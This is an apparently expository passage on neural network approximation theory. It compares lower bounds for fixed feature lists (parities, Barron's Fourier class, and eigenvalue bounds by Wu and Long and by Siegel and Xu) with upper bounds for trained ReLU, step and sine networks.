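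A small network can represent any one of these functions exactly. Take the parity of k chosen bits, and let z be the number of them that equal −1. The parity is $(-1)^z$, so it depends on the chosen bits only through their sum. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) uses this fact to build a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* (2017) describes the construction as a zigzag line through the possible values of the sum, with a neuron at each bend. In terms of z, the zigzag is

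$$(-1)^z=1-2\max(0,z)+4\max(0,z-1)-4\max(0,z-2)+\dots\pm4\max(0,z-k+1).$$

For three bits, z can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the formula gives 1, −1, 1 and −1. Since z is the sum of $(1-x_i)/2$ over the chosen bits, each term is a ReLU neuron with a weight of −1/2 on each chosen bit and zero on the others. So k neurons and a constant term can compute the parity of k bits. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) likewise proves that d hidden neurons can compute any parity of up to d bits.

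Even within networks, using the sum of the bits saves many neurons. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) starts from a construction with $2^k$ neurons, one for each pattern of the k bits, then uses the sum to compute the parity of three bits with four neurons.

For the parity of 100 bits, the zigzag needs 100 neurons, or 10,201 parameters by Barron's count. Fixed features need at least $2^{99}$, about $6.3\times10^{29}$, to bring the squared error on every parity down to 1/2. The network has this advantage because its input weights can change from one parity to the next. Suppose we freeze the neurons that compute the parity of 20 bits and refit only the output coefficients and the constant, with $x_1$, one of the 20 bits, as the new target. The frozen neurons treat all 20 bits alike, so their best approximation to $x_1$ is the average of the bits, which leaves a squared error of 0.95. Even when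 suitable weights exist, training may not find them.

### Parities of a few bits

The number of features is far smaller if we only ask for parities of exactly k bits. There are $\binom dk$ of them, so the same argument gives

$$n\ge(1-\varepsilon)\binom dk .$$

For fixed k, the number of parities of k bits chosen from d grows like $d^k$, a polynomial in d. With 100 bits, there are 161,700 parities of three bits. Approximating all of them to within a squared error of 0.1 requires at least 145,530 features, and using all 161,700 parities as features represents them exactly. For parities of ten bits instead of three, the number rises to about 17 trillion.

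A large but polynomial number of fixed features is enough to handle interactions among a few variables. A neural network for the same task is still much smaller. For example, computing the parity of three given bits out of 100 takes three ReLU neurons and a constant, or 307 parameters.

### The role of squared error

The bound for parities depends on how we measure error. Malykhin showed that parities are easier to approximate if we average the absolute error instead of its square. With $N=2^d$, there is a positive δ such that, for large d, $N^{1-\delta}$ features reach a mean absolute error of at most $N^{-\delta}$ on every parity.

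He adapted a construction by Alman and Williams. He wrote the d bits as 0 and 1 and used as features all products of up to k of them, where k is somewhat less than d/2. For a typical subset of the bits and a typical input, about d/4 of the chosen bits equal 1. A polynomial of degree k in this count can match the parity exactly for every count in a wide range around d/4. Extra features handle subsets and inputs with unusually many or few ones.

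On the few inputs that remain, the polynomial can be as large as about $2^{d/2}$. An error of this size on one of the $2^d$ inputs adds only about $2^{-d/2}$ to the mean absolute error, but it adds about 1 to the mean squared error. The construction therefore does not contradict the counting argument.

The number of features needed is still exponential in $d$ when the error is the mean absolute error. Malykhin (2026), in *Low-dimensional approximation of uniformly bounded orthonormal systems*, proves that reaching a sufficiently small constant error takes at least on the order of $\sqrt N=2^{d/2}$ features, but does not know whether this exponent is the best possible.

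The lower bound of $(1-\varepsilon)2^d$ features no longer holds if we count only the inputs on which the approximation is wrong and ignore the size of the error. Malykhin (2022), in *Widths and rigidity*, shows that about $\exp(Cd^{2/3})$ features, for some constant C, can match every parity exactly on all but a vanishing share of the inputs. That number grows more slowly than any exponential in d.

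Like parities, the first N sines and cosines become easier to approximate when we measure the mean absolute error. Sinai (2026) proves in *Nonrigidity of the trigonometric system in $L_p$ for $1\le p<2$* that a vanishing fraction of N features is enough. But this does not happen for all orthonormal functions. The d single bits $x_1,\dots,x_d$ are independent, and Malykhin (2020) shows that with d/2 features, the mean absolute error stays above a positive constant, even when averaged over the bits.

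### From orthogonal functions to single neurons

The lemma applies directly only to classes that contain many orthogonal functions. Kůrková and Sanguineti extended it to dictionaries whose units need not be orthogonal, provided that sums of units can produce orthogonal functions. Suppose that each of N orthonormal functions is a sum of units, or a limit of such sums, with absolute coefficients adding up to at most c. As with variation balls, a linear space within δ of every unit is within cδ of each orthonormal function. So cδ is at least $\sqrt{1-n/N}$, and the width of the dictionary satisfies

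$$W_n\ge\frac1c\sqrt{1-\frac nN}.$$

Step neurons on d fair bits are an example. The parity of k bits is also a staircase in z. It starts at 1 and then alternately falls and rises by 2, so

$$(-1)^z=1-2H(z-1)+2H(z-2)-\dots\pm2H(z-k),$$

where H is the step activation. A step neuron with zero weights supplies the constant. The absolute coefficients add up to 2k + 1, which is at most 2d + 1, so we can take c = 2d + 1. For 100 bits and $2^{99}$ features, there is a single step neuron on which the root-mean-square error is at least about 0.0035. The number of features is exponential here, but only at an accuracy that becomes finer in proportion to 1/d.

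If a dictionary can produce infinitely many orthonormal functions with the same c, we can make N as large as we like, and the width is at least 1/c for every n. Kůrková and Sanguineti found that this happens for periodic activations. Let the inputs be uniform on the unit cube and take the sine as the activation, with no limit on the weights. The functions $\sqrt2\sin(2\pi k\cdot x)$, where k is any vector of positive whole numbers, are orthonormal, and each is $\sqrt2$ times a neuron. Hence

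$$W_n\ge\frac1{\sqrt2}\quad\text{for every }n.$$

A high-frequency sine neuron itself has length about $1/\sqrt2$, so no finite list of features approximates the worst neurons noticeably better than the zero function does. But networks with n sine neurons approximate everything in the variation ball to within $1/\sqrt n$. The 1999 report also treats a square wave that switches between +1 and −1. Its neurons all have length 1, and the width is 1 for every n, so in the worst case fixed features do no better than the zero function. Both results need unlimited frequencies. If we bound the weights and biases of the sine neurons, the dictionary becomes compact and its width tends to zero.

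Step neurons on the cube also form a compact dictionary, so for them c has to grow with the number of orthogonal functions. Take the sine waves whose vectors k have entries from 1 to r. There are $r^d$ of them. As x moves through the cube, $k\cdot x$ ranges from 0 to at most dr, and over that range the sine rises and falls by at most 4dr in total. A staircase of step neurons can follow it with coefficients that add up to this amount. Scaling the waves to length 1 gives $c=4\sqrt2\,dr$. If $r^d=2n$, the general bound becomes

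$$W_n\ge\frac1{4\sqrt2\,dr}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt2}=\frac1{8d\,(2n)^{1/d}} .$$

Kůrková and Sanguineti prove a bound of this form for all sigmoids. Halving the bound takes $2^d$ times as many features, which is the curse of dimensionality. But the bound is weak at a fixed accuracy because it has a factor of $d$ in the denominator. At $n=2^{d-1}$, where $r=2$, it is only $1/(16d)$, or about 0.003 for 20 inputs.

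## Barron's Fourier class: where trained neurons beat every fixed basis

With unlimited frequencies, sine neurons beat every finite list of features. With step neurons on the cube, the lower bound is weak at any fixed accuracy. Barron's class lies between these cases. It contains waves of every frequency, but waves with higher frequencies must have smaller amplitudes. Barron proved an upper bound on the error of n neurons over this class and a lower bound on the error of any n fixed features, so we can compare the two directly.

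### Waves that shrink as their frequency grows

Let the inputs be uniform on the unit cube $[0,1]^d$. A wave $a\cos(\omega\cdot x+b)$ has amplitude $a$ and frequency vector $\omega$. We measure its frequency by $|\omega|_1=\sum_i|\omega_i|$, which is the total change of phase across the cube, in radians. A wave with $|\omega|_1=2\pi m$ therefore goes through $m$ full periods between two opposite corners.

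Barron's Fourier class with bound C contains every sum of a constant and waves $a_j\cos(\omega_j\cdot x+b_j)$ with $\sum_j|a_j||\omega_j|_1\le C$. It also allows a continuous range of frequencies, so the general definition uses an integral:

$$f(x)=f(0)+\int\big(e^{i\omega\cdot x}-1\big)\,F(d\omega),\qquad \int|\omega|_1\,|F(d\omega)|\le C .$$

Here F gives the amplitude and phase at each frequency. A single wave belongs to the class if its amplitude is at most $C/|\omega|_1$. The constant f(0) can have any size, so a useful list of fixed features must be able to produce constants.

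The components of ω can be any real numbers, not only multiples of 2π. This matters even for $f(x)=x_1$, whose Fourier series on the cube has a term of size 1/(πk) at frequency 2πk. Each term adds 2 to the weighted sum, so the sum is infinite. But $\sin(\delta x_1)/\delta$ is a single wave with C = 1, and it approaches $x_1$ as δ tends to zero. Barron shows by a related argument that linear functions have a moderate C.

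Every function in the class is continuously differentiable, and moving each coordinate by at most h changes its value by at most Ch. One continuous derivative does not guarantee membership, but continuous partial derivatives of order $\lfloor d/2\rfloor+2$ are enough to make C finite. For 40 variables, that means order 22. The class also contains functions with very large high-order derivatives, because it includes the wave $(C/|\omega|_1)\cos(\omega\cdot x)$ at any frequency $\omega$, and each partial derivative multiplies its amplitude by a component of $\omega$.

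### The upper bound: drawing neurons at random

For every function in the class, every sigmoid and every n, Barron proved that some network with n neurons and a constant term has a mean squared error of at most

$$\frac{(2C)^2}{n},$$

or a root-mean-square error of at most $2C/\sqrt n$. This holds for any input distribution on the cube. The input dimension affects the bound only through C.

The proof begins by writing the target, minus its value at 0, as an average of waves. Suppose for simplicity that the weighted sum of the target's amplitudes is exactly C. If we draw ω with probability proportional to $|\omega|_1|F(d\omega)|$, then f(x) − f(0) is the average of

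$$g_\omega(x)=\frac{C}{|\omega|_1}\big(\cos(\omega\cdot x+\theta_\omega)-\cos\theta_\omega\big),$$

where $\theta_\omega$ is the phase of F at ω. Frequent waves in this draw are not necessarily large ones, because the factor $1/|\omega|_1$ compensates for the weighting.

Each $g_\omega$ depends on x only through $z=\omega\cdot x/|\omega|_1$, which lies between −1 and 1. Its slope in z is at most C, so it rises and falls by at most 2C in total. A sum of step neurons can approximate it with coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most 2C. Therefore f − f(0) lies in the variation ball of the step neurons, enlarged by a factor of 2C.

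The remaining step is the sampling argument, which Barron credits to the mathematician Bernard Maurey. According to Siegel and Xu, Barron was the first to use it for neural networks. Approximate f − f(0) as closely as we like by a finite average $f^*=\sum_jp_jg_j$, where every $g_j$ is a step neuron multiplied by 2C or −2C, and the probabilities $p_j$ add up to 1. Now draw n of these neurons independently with those probabilities, and let $f_n$ be their plain average. The expected value of $f_n$ is $f^*$. The deviations of different draws are independent, so their inner products average to zero, and only the squared terms remain:

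$$\mathbb E\,\|f_n-f^*\|^2=\frac1n\Big(\sum_jp_j\|g_j\|^2-\|f^*\|^2\Big)\le\frac{(2C)^2}{n}.$$

At least one draw has an error no larger than the average, and we take that draw as the network. The term $\|f^*\|^2$ is large enough to cover the small difference between $f^*$ and f − f(0). The accuracy of an opinion poll similarly depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size. Here the population is the set of all step neurons on the cube, which grows enormously with d, but the formula contains only the length of each neuron and the sample size.

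For a smooth sigmoid, we replace each step with a steep copy of the sigmoid. With the logistic curve, input weights of order $\sqrt n\ln n$ make the copies steep enough to keep the same rate.

Two small changes improve the constant. In a note added in proof, Barron subtracts 1/2 from every sigmoid with values between 0 and 1 and adjusts the constant term. This halves the largest possible length of a neuron and reduces the bound to C²/n. Measuring the waves from the centre of the cube instead of a corner halves the range of z, which reduces the bound by another factor of 4, to C²/(4n).

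The probabilities for drawing these neurons come from F, which describes the target. A different target needs a different draw, so the neurons are not fixed features.

### The lower bound: counting low-frequency cosines

For any list of n features, the worst root-mean-square error over the class satisfies

$$W_n\ge\kappa\,\frac Cd\,n^{-1/d},$$

where Barron shows that κ is at least $1/(8\pi e^{\pi-1})$, or about 0.0047. (Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, restates this for the squared error with a factor of C/d, but squaring the theorem gives (C/d)².)

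The proof uses the cosines $\cos(2\pi k\cdot x)$, where k is a vector of d non-negative whole numbers. They are orthogonal on the cube, and all but the constant have squared length 1/2. The proof takes the first 2n of them in order of increasing $|k|_1$, and m denotes the largest $|k|_1$ among these.

By the orthogonality lemma, n features leave at least half of the squared length of one of these cosines. The squared error on that cosine is therefore at least 1/4, so its root-mean-square error is at least 1/2. The cosine itself may be too large for the class, but $C/(2\pi|k|_1)$ times the cosine belongs to it. Since $|k|_1$ is at most m, this scaling gives

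$$W_n\ge\frac{C}{4\pi m}.$$

It remains to find out how large m has to be. The number of vectors k with $|k|_1\le m$ is

$$\binom{m+d}{d}=\prod_{i=1}^{d}\Big(1+\frac mi\Big)\ge\Big(1+\frac md\Big)^d .$$

We need this number to be at least 2n, and some m no larger than $d(2n)^{1/d}$ is enough. Hence

$$W_n\ge\frac{C}{4\pi d\,(2n)^{1/d}} .$$

This has the form of the theorem with κ = 1/(8π), about 0.04. Barron's constant is smaller because he estimates the same binomial coefficient more loosely.

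For fixed d, the exponent −1/d cannot be improved. We can divide the cube into $n=r^d$ small cubes of side 1/r and use one feature for each, equal to 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. We then approximate the target on each small cube by its value at the centre. Every point in a small cube is within 1/(2r) of the centre in each coordinate, so the error is at most C/(2r), which is $\tfrac12Cn^{-1/d}$. The best fixed features therefore have an error between $\tfrac{C}{8\pi d}n^{-1/d}$ and $\tfrac{C}{2}n^{-1/d}$ when n has the form $r^d$.

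The error bound for networks falls like $n^{-1/2}$, so networks have the better rate whenever $d$ is at least 3. In one dimension, the grid's rate of $1/n$ is better than the $n^{-1/2}$ from the sampling argument, but step neurons can also achieve $1/n$ by placing their jumps on the same grid.

### Exponential in what?

The lower bound's implications for fixed features depend on whether we hold d or the error fixed. The bound does not show that fixed features always need exponentially many terms to reach a useful accuracy.

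For fixed d, halving the lower bound takes $2^d$ times as many features, whereas halving the network's error bound takes only 4 times as many neurons. But for fixed C and growing d, the lower bound doesn't limit how few features can reach an error above κC/d, because $n^{-1/d}$ is never more than 1. For example, when C = 10 and d = 40, Barron's κ gives a lower bound of about 0.0012 for one feature. Halving it takes $2^{40}$ features, about 1.1 trillion, while a network needs at most about 1.2 billion neurons to reach that halved error. So there is a large gap, but only at errors below about 0.001.

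The proof gives a stronger lower bound than the formula, though. Suppose we want an error of 0.1, still with C = 10 and d = 40. There are $\binom{47}{7}$ cosines with $|k|_1\le7$. The step $W_n\ge C/(4\pi m)$ with m = 7 shows that half that many fixed features, about 31 million, still leave an error of at least 0.11. By the sampling bound, 40,000 neurons are enough to reach 0.1.

Doubling d to 80 raises the lower bound on the number of features to about 2.9 billion, while the number of neurons stays the same. The bound grows as a polynomial of degree 7 in d. In general, the degree is about C/(4πε) for an error of ε.

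The number of fixed features needed cannot grow exponentially in d while C and ε stay fixed, because polynomials of the input can approximate the whole class with polynomially many terms. As with neurons and their variation ball, it is enough to approximate single waves of amplitude $C/|\omega|_1$. If $|\omega|_1$ is at least C/ε, the wave has an amplitude of at most ε, so zero approximates it to within ε. For the remaining waves, the phase changes by at most C/(2ε) between the centre of the cube and any other point, so a Taylor polynomial about the centre has an error below ε once its degree p is large enough. This p depends on C and ε but not on d, and the polynomials of degree at most p form a space of dimension $\binom{p+d}{d}$. For C = 10 and ε = 0.1, degree 132 is enough. With 40 variables, this gives an enormous number of features, but the number still grows only polynomially in d.

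### Exponentially many features at an error of one half

The number of features required for a constant error does become exponential in d if C grows in proportion to d. Let C = 2πd, and consider the cosines $\cos(2\pi k\cdot x)$ for which every component of k is 0 or 1. There are $2^d$ of them, one for each subset of the variables, as with parities. Their frequencies satisfy $|\omega|_1\le2\pi d$, so they all belong to the class at their full amplitude of 1.

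The lemma shows that $2^{d-1}$ fixed features leave a root-mean-square error of at least 1/2 on at least one of these cosines. With no features except the constant, the error on every non-constant cosine is 0.71. In 40 variables, about 550 billion fixed features are not enough to guarantee an error below 1/2. By the bound (2C)²/n, about 1.0 million trained neurons are enough to guarantee an error of at most 1/2 on every function in the class.

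| Input dimension | Fixed features that still leave an error of at least 1/2 | Neurons sufficient for an error of 1/2, from (2C)²/n | The same, from C²/(4n) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 512 | 63,166 | 3,948 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 252,662 | 15,792 |
| 40 | about 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 1,010,648 | 63,166 |

For ten variables, the guaranteed number of neurons is larger than the lower bound on the number of features, so the two results do not prove that networks have an advantage. With the bound (2C)²/n, the number of neurons is the smaller of the two from 19 variables on, and with C²/(4n), it is smaller from 14 on. Counting parameters instead of neurons does not change the conclusion for 40 variables, since a million neurons have about 42 million parameters.

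As with the parities, a billion fixed features leave an error above 1/2 on almost all of these cosines. But a network can approximate any one of them to within 1/2 using at most 80 step neurons and a constant. Each cosine is a function of $z=k\cdot x$, which runs from 0 to at most 40, and the cosine changes sign twice per period. A staircase that equals 1/2 where the cosine is positive and −1/2 where it is negative is never off by more than 1/2. It has at most 80 jumps, and each jump takes one neuron. The bound of a million is much larger because it covers every mixture of waves in the class.

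With C = 2πd, d = 40 and the same number of features, the general formula $\kappa(C/d)n^{-1/d}$ gives an error of only about 0.015, less than half the error above.

### How large C can be

A value of C proportional to d is not unusual. For example, the Gaussian $e^{-|x|^2/2}$ has C of about 0.8d if we compute it from the function's ordinary Fourier transform. Barron lists many functions with moderate values of C, along with rules for building new ones. For instance, if we multiply two functions, the product's C is at most the first function's C times the sum of the second's Fourier amplitudes, plus the second function's C times the sum of the first's.

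But C can also grow exponentially with d. Barron warns in 1994 that this happens for many functions that depend only on the distance from a point, and for many products of one-variable functions. An example is

$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt2\cos(2\pi x_i),$$

which has a root-mean-square size of 1 for every d. Moving one coordinate from 0 to 1/2 while the others stay at 0 changes f from $2^{d/2}$ to $-2^{d/2}$. A function in the class can change by at most C/2 over that distance, so C is at least $4\cdot2^{d/2}$. Writing the product as a sum of waves gives $C=2\pi d\,2^{d/2}$, or about 264 million for 40 variables. For a squared error of 0.01, the bound (2C)²/n then requires about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ neurons. Such a number does not mean that networks fail on this function, because (2C)²/n is only an upper bound. If C is exponential in d, the lower bound for fixed features becomes worse still, since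 the number of features it requires grows like the d-th power of C.

C also doesn't measure how many neurons a function needs. A single step neuron can compute exactly which of two 32-bit integers is larger, or whether at least half the input bits are 1 (the majority function). On inputs of 0s and 1s, Barron bounds C by πd times the sum of the absolute values of the function's parity coefficients. By this bound, C is at most about 6,635 for the integer comparison and at most πdM for a decision tree with M nodes, but for majority the sum grows faster than any polynomial in d.

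### Finding the neurons

The sampling proof shows that a good network exists, but it draws the neurons from a distribution we would know only if we already knew the target. Barron uses a theorem by Lee Jones to show that building the network one neuron at a time achieves the same bound, so each search involves only one neuron's parameters.

Even this search can have many local minima. Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds accurate networks for this class in time polynomial in the number of variables. He concluded that networks avoid the curse of dimensionality in approximation error but not in computation. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks*, note that the search for the next neuron is often NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in every case unless P = NP.

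### What later work found about the class

Barron knew that sigmoidal networks could not achieve a better root-mean-square rate on this class than $n^{-1/2-1/d}$, and his bound gave $n^{-1/2}$. The best rate lies between these, and the gap closes as $d$ grows. Siegel and Xu (2020) proved in *High-Order Approximation Rates for Shallow Neural Networks* that networks of cosine neurons achieve $n^{-1/2-1/d}$, and that no better exponent is possible if the output coefficients stay bounded.

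The first step is to rewrite the target as a sum of waves whose frequencies lie on a shifted grid. These waves are orthogonal on a slightly larger cube. The network then keeps the n waves with the largest values of amplitude divided by (1 + frequency), where adding 1 avoids division by zero. Since the best fixed features have an error of order $n^{-1/d}$, choosing the waves to suit the target improves the rate by exactly a factor of $\sqrt n$. The constants in this result can be exponential in d, so the older bound may be more useful when there are many variables.

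A similar gap appears for functions that are limited in space as well as in frequency. Parhi and Unser, in *Modulation Spaces and the Curse of Dimensionality*, measure functions by their frequencies within a moving window. With smoothness s, the best n fixed features give an error of order $n^{-s/(2d)}$. Choosing n terms from a suitable orthonormal basis after seeing the target gives $n^{-1/2-s/(2d)}$, again smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$. This method uses no neurons, so the advantage comes from adapting the terms to the target, and sigmoids are only one way to do that. Barron likewise wrote that he studied sigmoids because people used them, not because they were uniquely suited to the task.

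The Fourier condition is also stricter than it needs to be. Siegel and Xu showed that sigmoidal networks still achieve $n^{-1/2}$ if we weight each amplitude by the square root of one plus its frequency rather than by the frequency, although the constant is then exponential in $d$. The condition even excludes single step neurons on the cube, since every function in Barron's class is continuous. After rescaling, Barron's class fits inside the step neurons' variation ball, which is larger. Siegel and Xu measured the difference by covering each class with $2^n$ balls of equal radius. As $n$ grows, the radius needed for the Fourier class shrinks faster, by a factor of about $n^{1/(2d)}$. Barron's argument therefore underestimates how hard it is to approximate step neurons with fixed features, and finding the exact rate requires orthogonal functions that his class does not contain.

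## Eigenvalues: how hard step, ReLU and smooth neurons are for fixed features

The counting argument requires finding many orthogonal functions in a class or its convex hull, and a poor choice, such as Barron's waves for step neurons, gives a poor bound. Wu and Long bound the width without this search. They draw neurons at random and calculate the smallest average squared error that n fixed features can achieve. The worst squared error is at least as large as the average, so this is a lower bound on the squared width. If the neurons can point in any direction, it is also nearly an upper bound.

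### Averaging over random neurons

Let $h_v$ be a neuron with parameters v, drawn from some probability distribution, and let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be an orthonormal basis of the span of our features. By Pythagoras, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb E_v\|h_v\|^2-\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_v\langle h_v,u_i\rangle^2 .$$

The first term does not depend on the features, so we want the second to be as large as possible. If x and x′ are two independent inputs, then $\langle h_v,u\rangle^2$ is the average of $h_v(x)h_v(x')u(x)u(x')$. Averaging over v as well gives

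$$\mathbb E_v\langle h_v,u\rangle^2=\mathbb E_{x,x'}\big[K(x,x')\,u(x)\,u(x')\big],\qquad K(x,x')=\mathbb E_v\big[h_v(x)\,h_v(x')\big].$$

The function K is the kernel of the random neurons. For a step neuron with no bias and a uniformly random direction, K(x, x′) is the probability that the neuron outputs 1 on both x and x′. If θ is the angle between x and x′, this probability is 1/2 − θ/(2π).

A kernel works like a symmetric matrix with a row and a column for every input. It has orthonormal eigenfunctions $e_1,e_2,\dots$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge0$, which satisfy $\mathbb E_{x'}[K(x,x')e_j(x')]=\lambda_je_j(x)$. In terms of these,

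$$\mathbb E_v\langle h_v,u\rangle^2=\sum_j\lambda_j\langle u,e_j\rangle^2 .$$

So $\lambda_j$ is the average squared component of a random neuron along $e_j$, and the eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of a neuron.

Now add this up over the n basis functions. The total weight on $\lambda_j$ is $\sum_i\langle u_i,e_j\rangle^2$, which is at most 1 because $e_j$ has length 1. All the weights together add up to at most n. The best we can do is to put a weight of 1 on each of the n largest eigenvalues, by using $e_1,\dots,e_n$ as features. The smallest possible average squared error is therefore the sum of the other eigenvalues, and

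$$W_n^2\ \ge\ \sum_{j>n}\lambda_j .$$

This is the calculation behind principal component analysis, with neurons in place of data points. The bound holds for every distribution of v, so we can choose the one that makes it largest. The counting argument is the special case where we draw uniformly from N orthonormal functions. The kernel then has N eigenvalues equal to 1/N, and those after the first n sum to 1 − n/N. Wu and Long found a similar bound in a 1968 paper by Ismagilov, who used it for a different purpose.

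### Why rotations make the bound nearly exact

The worst neuron's error is not much larger than the average here, although in principle it could be. To see why, take inputs on a circle, and let each step neuron output 1 on a half-circle centred at a random angle. The eigenfunctions are the constant, with eigenvalue 1/4, and the sines and cosines of odd frequency k, each with eigenvalue $1/(\pi k)^2$. With the constant and the sine and cosine of frequency 1 as features, the average squared error is 1/4 − 2/π², or about 0.047.

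All of these neurons are rotations of one another, and rotating a wave of frequency 1 gives another combination of the same sine and cosine. Rotation therefore doesn't change the span of the three features, so every neuron has the same error. The worst case equals the average, and the width for three features is exactly the square root of 0.047, or 0.22. With 101 features, the same calculation gives 0.032.

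In higher dimensions, let the inputs be uniform on the unit sphere in $\mathbb{R}^d$, and let the neurons be σ(v·x) with v uniform on the same sphere. The eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, which are polynomials on the sphere grouped by degree. There are d of degree 1 and (d − 1)(d + 2)/2 of degree 2. All harmonics of degree k have the same eigenvalue $\mu_k$, and rotating one of them gives a combination of harmonics of the same degree. So if the first n eigenfunctions consist of all the harmonics of certain degrees, the squared width of these neurons is exactly the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

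If n falls in the middle of a degree, we can leave out the incomplete one. Wu and Long show that adding one more degree multiplies the number of features by at most d + 1. If the sum of the remaining eigenvalues falls like $n^{-s}$, leaving out the incomplete degree therefore costs a factor of at most about $d^s$ in squared error. For step and ReLU neurons, s is of order 1/d, so this factor stays bounded as d grows. (Their kernels skip every second degree from some point on. The number of features can then grow by a factor of order d² at a time, but the factor in the error still stays bounded.)

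The bound extends to neurons with biases and different weight lengths if we take the largest eigenvalue sum over all allowed biases and lengths. A dictionary and its variation ball have the same width, so the bound also holds for the ball.

The eigenvalues are easy to calculate. Let $P_k$ be the Legendre polynomial of degree k for dimension d, scaled so that $P_k(1)=1$. Then

$$\mu_k=\eta_k^2,\qquad \eta_k=\mathbb E\,[\sigma(t)P_k(t)],\qquad t=v\cdot x .$$

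This is an integral over one variable, whatever the input dimension, so we can calculate the width numerically even for activations whose eigenvalues have no simple formula.

### Step and ReLU neurons on the sphere

Let the activation be $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)^\alpha$ for a whole number α. This is the step activation for α = 0 and ReLU for α = 1. For these neurons, Wu and Long prove that

$$W_n^2\ \ge\ C_{d,\alpha}\,n^{-(2\alpha+1)/(d-1)},$$

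where $C_{d,\alpha}$ is at least 1 divided by a polynomial in d. For step neurons, it is of order 1/d.

With $2^d$ features, the factor that depends on n is still about 1/2 for step neurons and 1/8 for ReLU. The squared error on step neurons is therefore at least of order 1/d, so the root-mean-square error is at least of order $1/\sqrt d$. The parities gave a weaker lower bound on the root-mean-square error, of order 1/d, for a similar number of features, although with bits as inputs.

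In $d$ dimensions, halving the bound on the squared error takes $2^{d-1}$ times as many features for step neurons and $2^{(d-1)/3}$ times as many for ReLU. When $d = 31$, that is about a billion times as many for step neurons and 1,024 times as many for ReLU. The kink in a ReLU is much easier to approximate than the jump in a step, although both factors grow exponentially with $d$.

The lower bound holds for the average over random directions, so the difficulty is not limited to a few unusual neurons. Wu and Long use it to show that random features fail on every neuron of this kind.

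### Exact rates inside a solid region

Siegel and Xu studied the same activations on solid regions such as the unit ball, with biases that move the boundary of a neuron through the region. For fixed d and growing n, they found the exact rate for fixed features, in root-mean-square error:

$$W_n\ \asymp\ n^{-(2\alpha+1)/(2d)} .$$

Here $\asymp$ means equal up to constant factors. Networks with n neurons achieve

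$$n^{-1/2-(2\alpha+1)/(2d)}$$

on the whole variation ball. Squaring the width gives Wu and Long's exponent with d in place of d − 1, because the unit sphere in d dimensions is a surface of dimension d − 1.

The lower bound uses thin bumps instead of Barron's waves. Suppose we build both from step neurons, with coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most 1. A wave that rises and falls N times then has amplitude at most of order 1/N. A single bump of thickness 1/N needs only one step up and one step down, so it can have height 1/2. It is nonzero only on a slab with volume of order 1/N, so its root-mean-square size is of order $1/\sqrt N$, much larger than the wave's 1/N. With about $N^{d-1}$ directions and N parallel positions for each, there are about $N^d$ bumps, roughly as many as the waves with frequencies up to N.

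Bumps in different directions overlap, so they are not orthogonal. Siegel and Xu therefore use a smooth profile whose integral against any polynomial of degree up to 2d − 2 is zero. This makes the overlaps small enough for a variant of Barron's lemma. Suppose that for each of 2n functions, the absolute inner products with the others add up to at most half the smallest squared length. If we scale all the functions to length 1, the sum in Bessel's inequality is at most 3/2 instead of 1, so their squared projections onto the span of any n features average at most 3/4. The width is therefore at least half the smallest original length.

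With about $N^d$ bumps of size $1/\sqrt N$, this gives a width of order $n^{-1/(2d)}$ for step neurons, compared with $n^{-1/d}$ from Barron's waves. Halving the error therefore takes $4^d$ times as many features instead of $2^d$ times. Siegel and Xu first published the stronger lower bound in 2021.

For the upper bound, we can use a grid of step neurons as the fixed features. The boundary of a step neuron has d free parameters, d − 1 for its direction and one for its position, so n grid points are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. Moving a boundary by δ changes the output on a slab of volume of order δ, so the root-mean-square change is of order $\sqrt\delta$. The nearest grid neuron therefore approximates any given step neuron with a root-mean-square error of at most about $n^{-1/(2d)}$. For d = 1, this is the rate for the evenly spaced steps in the first example of a fixed list. For ReLU, a combination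 of several nearby grid neurons gives the better exponent 3/(2d).

Trained neurons improve on the grid by a factor of order $\sqrt n$. We first replace every neuron in the target by its approximation from the grid. This leaves a weighted sum of small errors, each of size about $n^{-(2\alpha+1)/(2d)}$. We then use Barron's sampling argument to approximate this sum with $n$ randomly drawn terms, which gives the extra factor. Siegel and Xu prove that the exponent for networks is the best possible if the output coefficients stay bounded. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026) reports the same rate for the largest error at any point.

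For ReLU neurons in ten dimensions, the Kolmogorov width falls like $n^{-0.15}$ and the error of networks falls like $n^{-0.65}$. The table shows how many times more units are needed to make the error ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

| Activation and input dimension | Fixed features | Trained neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, d = 10 | 4.6 million | 35 |
| Step, d = 10 | 10²⁰ | 66 |
| ReLU, d = 100 | 4.6 × 10⁶⁶ | 87 |

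These factors apply for fixed d once n is large enough. They do not determine how large the error is for a given number of features, because Siegel and Xu did not track how their constants depend on d. For example, one step of their lower-bound proof contains the factor $(3/4)^{d-1/2}$, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹³ for d = 100. With constants this small, the theorem might not give a useful bound for a million features in 100 dimensions. Wu and Long's constants are at worst polynomial in d, so their bound shows that the error stays above 1 divided by some polynomial in d until the number of features is exponential in d.

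### The accuracy at which the cost becomes exponential

That is also how Wu and Long define the curse of dimensionality. A lower bound of 1/poly(d) can be very small when d is large, even compared with the neuron itself. On the unit sphere, v·x has a mean square of 1/d, so a ReLU neuron without bias has a squared length of only 1/(2d). We should judge an approximation by comparing its squared error with 1/(2d).

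For large d, $\sqrt d\,(v\cdot x)$ is close to a standard normal variable z. We can then find how much of the neuron lies in each degree from its Hermite expansion, which uses polynomials that are orthogonal under the normal distribution. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) gives the expansion for ReLU:

$$\max(0,z)=\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}}+\frac z2+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}(z^2-1)+\dots,$$

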